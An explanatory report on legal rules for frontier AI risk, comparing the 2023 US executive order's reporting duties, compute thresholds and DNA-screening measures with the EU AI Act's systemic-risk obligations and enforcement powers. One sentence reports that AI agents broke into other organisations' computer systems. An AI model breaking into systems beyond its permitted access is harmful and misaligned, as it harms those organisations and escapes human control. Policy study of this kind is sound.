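# Binding and non-binding rules for frontier AI risk: enforceability, scope and penalties

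## What makes a rule binding, enforceable and broad in scope

Governments can address the gravest risks of advanced AI with binding or non-binding instruments. A binding instrument places a legal duty on those it covers. A non-binding instrument, such as a framework, a declaration or a company's promise, sets out actions that a company can legally refuse to take. The binding texts are often not the ones that describe the dangers most fully. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 had a subsection on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but it put no duty on the companies that build AI models. The EU AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, mentions the risk that AI helps people make such weapons only in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

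A rule's strength depends on whether it legally binds anyone, how precisely it states the duty, whether some body has the power to enforce it, and whether that body does so. Public debate tends to treat these as one thing. How much the rule covers is a separate matter.

These rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, five from American companies and one each from Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Four risks recur in the laws and frameworks about them. CBRN risk is the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattack risk is the risk that models find flaws in software and break into systems, or help people do so. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction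 and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Large-scale manipulation is the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people at once. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that such risks are concentrated in frontier models because many abilities have harmful as well as useful applications, and because people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more harm.

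### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three dimensions of rules in treaties and other international arrangements. Obligation means that a rule legally binds an actor, so others may judge the actor's conduct by legal rules and procedures. Precision means that the rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to resolve disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and each can be high while the others are low.

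Whether a rule is binding, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was binding, but its drafters wrote most of the commitments in general, even hortatory language and set up no independent authority. The Montreal Protocol, two years later, added precise and elaborate rules but still delegated little power to implement them. Agenda 21, which governments adopted at the Rio conference of 1992, is highly detailed on many subjects, but the governments clearly intended it not to bind them. In the United States, the Sherman Antitrust Act's ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" is vague, but courts have strong authority to apply it, and their precedents have supplied the detail.

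AI instruments vary in much the same way. The EU AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" resembles the Sherman Act because it is binding but loosely worded, and relies on a regulator to supply the details. A voluntary framework that specifies which dangerous abilities to test for, and at what level to stop, is closer to Agenda 21.

Drafters can weaken a binding rule through its own terms. Abbott and colleagues cite the articles of the International Monetary Fund, which oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, and arms control treaties that let a party withdraw when it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A precise rule can also constrain people less than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55, and drafters can use exact wording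 to create loopholes. But without a court or agency to interpret it, a vague rule usually favours those it governs, who can read it to suit themselves. This matters for AI laws that require a company to write and follow its own safety framework.

Enforceability here means that some body has the legal power to detect a breach and to impose a consequence. A regulator may be able to fine a company but have no good way of finding out what it did. Japan's 2025 AI law, by contrast, lets the government investigate and advise but contains no fines. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, therefore scores the two powers separately. Its "enforcement" heading covers regular reporting, outside audits, liability and the agency in charge, while its "sanctions" heading covers criminal charges, fines and temporary injunctions.

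Whether a regulator uses its power depends on budgets, staff and political will, and the text of a law cannot settle it. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legal force improves compliance. They also treated a rule's content as separate, because an explicitly non-binding declaration could have exactly the same substance as a treaty or statute. They did not assume that more legalized rules are better. Actors comply with rules for reasons besides their legal status, including reputation and the hope that others will do the same.

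### Statutes, orders, codes and promises

Most instruments that governments and companies have produced on frontier AI fall into four types, which differ in whom they bind and how easy they are to undo.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whomever the text covers, companies included | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Slowly, since repeal takes a new act |
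| US executive order | Federal agencies; companies only through a power that already exists in law | The sitting president or any successor; a court; in most cases Congress | In a day, if the president wishes |
| EU code of practice | No company directly, since the legal duties are in the AI Act | EU officials and the drafters they convene, without new legislation | In months |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, in law | The company that made it | At once |

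The EU code of practice is non-binding, but it gives a binding law, the AI Act, much of its practical meaning. Companies may sign the code to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that declines breaks no rule, but the Act still applies to it, and it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Executive orders are instructions from the president to the executive branch, though they are easily mistaken for laws. They usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. In the leading case, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the nation's steel mills in 1952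 to keep them running through a threatened strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. In a concurring opinion that courts still follow, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

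An executive order can bind companies where Congress has already authorized the president to do so. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies give priority to contracts for national defence and to allocate materials and services. Richards describes how President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry processors operating during the pandemic. The 2023 order on AI used the same act to require reports from companies developing models above a certain size. Most of the order's paragraphs were directed at federal agencies, and one put a legal duty on a handful of companies. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classes the whole order as "hard law" because of that reporting duty. The label fits the duty but is misleading for nearly everything else in the order, which is a good reason always to say who is bound.

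A president can revoke an executive order "without delay" and without consulting the other branches, as Richards puts it. A 1992 order, for example, required federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. President Clinton revoked it in 1993, President George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and President Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. President Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Congress can make an order's terms last by writing them into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to remove them must then follow the procedure the statute sets.

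### The parts of scope

Scope is the range of risks, developers, models, activities and territory that an instrument covers, minus its exemptions. A law can be strict in every other respect and still not cover a particular danger that falls outside one of these limits.

A rule's scope depends on the risks, developers, activities and territory it covers. California's statute covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack and loss of control but leaves out manipulation. Lawmakers often reserve the heavier duties for companies with large revenues, which spares universities and start-ups but may also spare a small company with a very capable model. A rule may begin to apply at training, at public release or somewhere in between, and one that starts at release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever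 it has its headquarters, but exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

Rules that regulate only models are limited in scope. Sexton notes that products such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork are systems built around a model, connecting it to tools so that it can operate a computer by itself. In Sexton's view, rules written for models will not cover these systems, although the systems carry risks of their own.

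### How compute thresholds work

Legislators mostly decide which models a law covers by counting computation. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in operations (single arithmetic steps, often written FLOP). The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. At that rate, about 1,000 chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, and about 10,000 would need a year to reach 10²⁶. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they take more chips or more time.

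The main laws use two training-compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold based on its capabilities. Sexton points out that the two state laws do not explicitly provide this power.

The case for measuring training computation is practical, since computation is not harmful in itself. More training computation has been associated with better performance, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. A company can estimate the total before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The firm that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning any secrets. Because large amounts of computation are expensive, a high threshold exempts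 small developers. Heim and Koessler concluded that computation was the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but warned that it is a crude proxy for risk and should generally not determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as two trends push for opposite changes. As chips get cheaper, more models cross it. Sexton cites a count of at least 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it.

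Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could therefore miss capable models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', arguing that Anthropic trains more efficiently.

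Sources also disagree about which computation to count. Developers first train a model on text, a long stage called pretraining, and then train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. The EU AI Act's recitals count all of this training, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total. That argument is weaker now. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that the standard measure of pretraining quality does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining scores. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, but would have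 been hard to tell apart under a rule that counts only pretraining.

Testing what a model can do would be a more direct way to decide which models a rule covers, and McCandlish wants regulators to take such testing into account. But the tests are slow, open to dispute and impossible to run before the model exists. The EU partly avoids these problems by setting a low numerical threshold and allowing the Commission to designate models below it, though this works only if the Commission learns about those smaller models.

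## The 2023 US executive order and chemical, biological and nuclear risks

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order covered subjects ranging from visas for AI researchers to veterans' health care. Its fourth section, on safety and security, gave federal agencies a list of tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also contained the reporting duty for developers, which was based on the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

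### Which models the order covered

The duties on model developers concerned "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), defines these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels. Such a model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, and be useful in many contexts. It must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify to perform that well.

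The definition gave three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt a model from the definition. This was sensible, because people who obtain a model's weights (its parameters) can often remove them.

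A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before anyone has tested the model. Biden therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim thresholds. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses.

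The biological threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. At full rated speed, about 530 of Nvidia's A100 chips could reach 10²³ operations in a week, while 10,000 of them would need a year to reach 10²⁶. A well-funded university laboratory or a start-up could cross the lower threshold. *Reviewing the Structure of Current AI Regulations* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) describes the design as classifying models by both computation and field of use. This let the government look at specialised models that fell below the general threshold.

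Read strictly, the definition in section 3(k) would exclude many of the models that the 10²³ threshold seemed designed to cover, because a model trained only on genetic sequences was not obviously trained on "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. But section 4.2(b) directed Commerce to require reports on "any model" above the thresholds, so in the interim the reporting requirement probably covered models that did not meet the definition.

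At first, the general threshold covered few, if any, models. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, a comparison of EU and US policy written in early 2024, reported no known model above 10²⁶. In September 2024, Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the duty also applied to companies planning such a model, so it could take effect before any model exceeded the threshold.

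### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring ongoing reports from developers. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how they kept the weights secure. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and explain what they had done in response.

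The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 320,000 A100 chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes technical standards, was to produce guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were in the definition of a dual-use model but not in this list.

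A larger limitation was that section 4.2(a) required only disclosure. Companies had to report tests they had already conducted, but the section did not require them to conduct any, fix a dangerous ability or delay a release. A developer that found its model gave real help with a pathogen had to tell the government, but could then release the model without breaching the reporting duty.

The order addressed even this duty to the Secretary of Commerce, and companies became subject to it only when Commerce acted. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

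### The Defense Production Act and its penalties

The survey's legal force came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code). The section allows the president to obtain information from any person by regulation, subpoena or other means. Congress added in 2003 that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no adequate data are available elsewhere.

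The Commerce Department justified applying a defence production law to AI models by arguing that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI. The government therefore needed to know which companies were building the most capable models, how reliable those models were and whether hostile actors could sabotage them. The department added that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries or terrorists who might use such models to develop weapons. This last argument covers the biological tests and is the furthest from an ordinary survey of military suppliers.

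The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office responsible for the survey, publishes regulations that set out the consequences of ignoring its surveys. The bureau could subpoena a company that did not respond. If the company still refused, the government could ask a federal district court to order a response, and the court could punish disobedience as contempt. Wilful failure to answer was also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The next section of the Act let the president seek an injunction against a violation that had occurred or was about to occur.

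A fine of $10,000 is negligible to a large technology company and far smaller than the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. The court order and the threat of prison were more serious, but they applied only to a failure to provide information. Section 705 set no penalty for the dangers that the information might reveal.

The Act also barred officials from publishing companies' confidential answers unless withholding them would harm national defence. An official who wilfully broke this rule risked the same fine and prison term as a company that refused to answer. The government could therefore learn that a model was dangerous without the public or other governments finding out.

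### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

Biden had called for continuing reports, which a one-time survey could not provide. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Any American person or organisation would have to notify it each quarter of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or of very large computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that stopped such work would have to keep confirming this for seven more quarters.

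The proposal settled some technical points that the order had left open. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It defined training to include pretraining and also fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that Heim and Koessler preferred to leave out. It also raised the networking speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

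The proposal was narrower than the order on biological risk. It left models above the 10²³ threshold to "a separate survey", so the permanent quarterly system would not have covered the part of the scheme written specifically for biology.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), expected the reports to inform later policy and thought their contents might lead to further licensing controls.

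Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and it never came into force. It would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists that part as ending at section 702.6.

### Section 4.4 and the screening of DNA orders

Section 4.4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and its first half called for studies. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and how AI might help counter them. The resulting report to the president had to identify the types of model that might pose such risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of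 AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. One subject was whether AI developers should be able to train models on pathogen data that the government hosts or funds.

The second half dealt with synthetic nucleic acids, the DNA and RNA that companies make to order for laboratories. Someone who has designed a dangerous virus on a computer still has to make it, and ordering the DNA is one way to begin. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. This safeguard works whether the design came from an AI model, a textbook or the customer's own expertise, so it does not depend on correctly measuring the model's abilities.

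The executive order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework to "encourage" suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen purchases, but did not require them to screen. The framework was to include criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking customers and reporting suspicious orders. The executive order also told NIST to work with the industry on technical specifications "for possible use".

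Within 180 days of the framework's release, every agency that funded life-sciences research had to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier that refused to screen would break no law but would lose federally funded customers. Privately funded buyers, however, could still use suppliers that did not screen. Homeland Security also had to design stress tests of the screening systems and report the results each year.

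Section 4.1(b) of the order required the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether a model's outputs could present nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and guardrails to reduce those threats. Section 4.7 required agencies to review the security of their own data before release, in case someone could use it to train a model that helps with CBRN weapons.

### Who was bound, and to do what

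The order's provisions on grave risks had quite different legal effects.

| Provision | Who had to act | What the order required | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a), models | Commerce, then developers | Reports on training, security and red-team results | Binding once Commerce used the Defense Production Act |
| 4.2(a), clusters | Commerce, then owners of large clusters | Reports on location and computing power | Binding on the same basis |
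| 4.2(c) | Commerce | Proposed rules on foreign customers who train large models with US cloud providers | None until a final rule |
| 4.4(b), funding | Agencies that fund life-sciences research | A funding condition on purchases of synthetic DNA | Indirect, through customers |
| 4.4(b), framework | OSTP and NIST | Screening methods for suppliers to adopt | None |
| 4.1(b) and 4.7 | Energy and other agencies | Tools for testing models; reviews of federal data | None |
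| 4.4(a) | Homeland Security and Defense | Studies and recommendations | None |

Calling the whole order non-binding is therefore imprecise in two ways. First, developers above the threshold had a legal duty backed by a criminal penalty. On the three dimensions of Abbott and colleagues, that duty was legally obligatory, used a numerical test and gave an agency the power to demand answers. Second, even the studies that required nothing from companies were compulsory for the departments assigned to them, so Homeland Security had to evaluate CBRN risks.

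An agency's duty, however, is much less enforceable than a company's. If a department missed a deadline, the president could reprimand or dismiss its head, but outsiders generally could not force the department to comply. Executive orders usually state that they create no right enforceable in court. The order's definition of "agency" also excluded independent regulatory agencies, which Biden could only encourage to take part in some of the work.

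### Convergence Analysis's comparison with the EU

Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group, compared how the rules of the United States, the EU and China dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as of May 2024. The American order gave the subject far more attention than the others did. The group listed provisions in the order's definitions, testing programme and reporting duties, and the whole of section 4.4. It found no specific binding requirements in China or the EU for models that could help people develop CBRN weapons. The EU AI Act only noted, in a recital, that international approaches had identified such risks, though the EU's later code of practice deals with them at more length.

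Convergence Analysis called the studies and reports that Biden had ordered important but "largely non-binding and exploratory", since they left it unclear what regulation would follow. It wanted mandatory safety and security requirements for dual-use models, and judged current and near-future regulation "wholly insufficient given the scale of potential risks".

The criticism is correct if it means that the order did not require any company to make its model safer. It would be wrong as a description of the entire order, and Convergence Analysis's own list includes the compulsory reports on biological red-teaming and the 10²³ threshold. Convergence Analysis is less careful in its companion paper on regulatory structure, where it writes that the order "lacks binding regulation" after describing the mandatory reporting for biological models.

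Evidence at the time was mixed on how urgently the missing requirements were needed. Convergence Analysis wrote that AI was already demonstrably able to make biological and chemical weapons easier to create. Its best example was a drug-discovery model that researchers had modified to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, the model produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. But the same article also reported that studies by RAND and OpenAI had found the language models of the day no more open to misuse for such weapons than ordinary internet searches. The drug-discovery model was small and specialised, which gives some support to Biden's decision to set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, although it was a chemistry model and the order set no equivalent threshold for chemistry.

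### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which also revoked many of Biden's other orders. A White House (2025) letter to the Speaker of the House confirmed the revocation that March.

Biden's instruction to Commerce to collect continuing reports lapsed that day, along with the interim thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²³. Agencies also no longer had a duty under the order to complete unfinished tasks, such as the annual reports on DNA screening. The Defense Production Act and Commerce's general regulations on industrial surveys were unaffected, so a president could demand similar information again without a new law as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

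The revocation did not automatically undo the work agencies had already done under Biden's order, which could stand if it passed a review. Three days later, Trump signed a further order (Federal Register, 2025) requiring his advisers to review all of that work and identify actions that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", granting whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

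DNA screening survived as a policy, but its details remained unsettled. OSTP issued its screening framework in April 2024. In May 2025, Trump signed an order on biological research that directed the office to revise or replace the framework. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and customers.

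Government testing of models continued under a new name. Commerce had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute tested models by agreement with their developers, so it did not need the reporting power. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it as the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. Unlike the compulsory reports, which had depended on the president's support, the voluntary tests needed only an agency and companies willing to cooperate. Trump's 2026 order on frontier models has since revived some of the 2023 order's other tasks in similar form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

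## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models for large-scale dangers and reduce any they find. Executive Order 14110 imposed neither duty. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but no authority could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, gained the power to investigate and fine the models' developers. The Commission's AI Office carries out this work, and by October it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems over the summer.

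### How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

The Act reserves its strictest model rules for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. The article sets no numerical threshold, so the AI Office supplied one as guidance. According to the law firm Steptoe, the office considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

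The EU's systemic-risk rules probably do not cover specialised biological models, which the 2023 US order covered above the same amount of training computation. A model trained only on genetic sequences can perform only a narrow range of tasks, so it would probably fail the generality test however much computation was used to train it.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Steptoe describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve.

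A model trained above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to have such capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, and can do so without new legislation. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text in force on 27 July 2026.

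A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations still has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, and its developer has the same duty to notify the Commission. In practice, the developer may be the only one who knows that the model is this capable.

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test or the developer learns that it will, which can be before the model exists. With the notice, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the stricter rules apply.

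The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of the Act, mentions the quality and size of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models built to work as agents. A company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must keep a public list of the models in the class.

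### The duties in Article 55

Developers of systemic-risk models have four duties, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and a record of the results.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use.
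- They must keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties apply in addition to those for all general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy. A company that released a model before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

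Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, and it names no dangerous ability to test for. A developer does not need anyone's permission to release a model, but it must notify the Commission, do the required work and be ready to defend that work afterwards. If it finds a dangerous ability, it must reduce the risk, whereas the 2023 order required it only to report the finding.

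### Where the texts name the risks

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in general terms, without mentioning weapons, hacking or loss of control. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread "at scale". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

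Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives examples of the systemic risks that general-purpose AI models could pose, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It also lists risks that international approaches have drawn attention to, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as lower barriers to developing weapons, as well as offensive cyber capabilities, problems in controlling models, and models that copy themselves. Courts use recitals to interpret the Act's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty.

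The code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its safety and security chapter says developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

| Text | Risks it names | Legal force |
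|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) | Large-scale harm, in general terms | Binding definition |
| Article 55 | "Systemic risks", with no list | Binding on developers |
| Recital 110 | Examples, including CBRN, cyberattack and loss of control | Guides interpretation only |
| Code of practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | Voluntary, but a way to prove compliance |

The more specific texts have less legal force. A company that refuses to sign the code still cannot ignore biological weapons, because a model that helped people make them would threaten public health and security on any ordinary reading of Article 3(65). But the Commission would have to argue this from the Act's general wording, whereas with a signatory it can point to a written promise to assess the risk.

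### How a voluntary code helps to prove compliance

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

Article 55(2) lets developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows neither has to devise its own "alternative adequate means of compliance" and persuade the Commission that they are good enough.

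A signatory commits to writing, implementing and updating a safety and security framework. Under this framework, according to CSET, the company identifies its model's systemic risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until they are. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless a company can conclusively rule out systemic risk with simpler ones.

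The weak point is that the company is the first to judge what is "acceptable". The AI Office can check that judgement, but it needs the staff and expertise to dispute a developer's account of its own model.

Signing the code of practice has advantages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research institute LawAI, notes that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on whether they follow the code. The Act also requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine. When the Commission confirmed the code in August 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

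A company that follows the code has good evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission could still, in principle, find a breach. Article 55 grants a formal presumption of conformity to companies that follow a harmonised standard, and it uses no such wording for the code.

According to Kroet (2025), the first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Because that chapter is the one that deals with CBRN risk, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation, xAI's partial signature covers these risks as well as a full one would.

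Meta refused to sign the code. According to Kroet, the company claimed that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Both companies must still comply with Article 55 for any systemic-risk model they place on the EU market.

### The Commission's powers and the 2026 amendments

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and expects to intensify them. If dialogue is not enough, it can request information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also tell the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

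The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave incomplete or misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored an order to act. A developer could therefore face the full 3% for a misleading answer even if its safety work was sound. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

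In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed procedures. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights and source code. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

Under the procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage. It can do this on the basis of an initial finding that the company has broken the law, without first opening formal proceedings. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each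 formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

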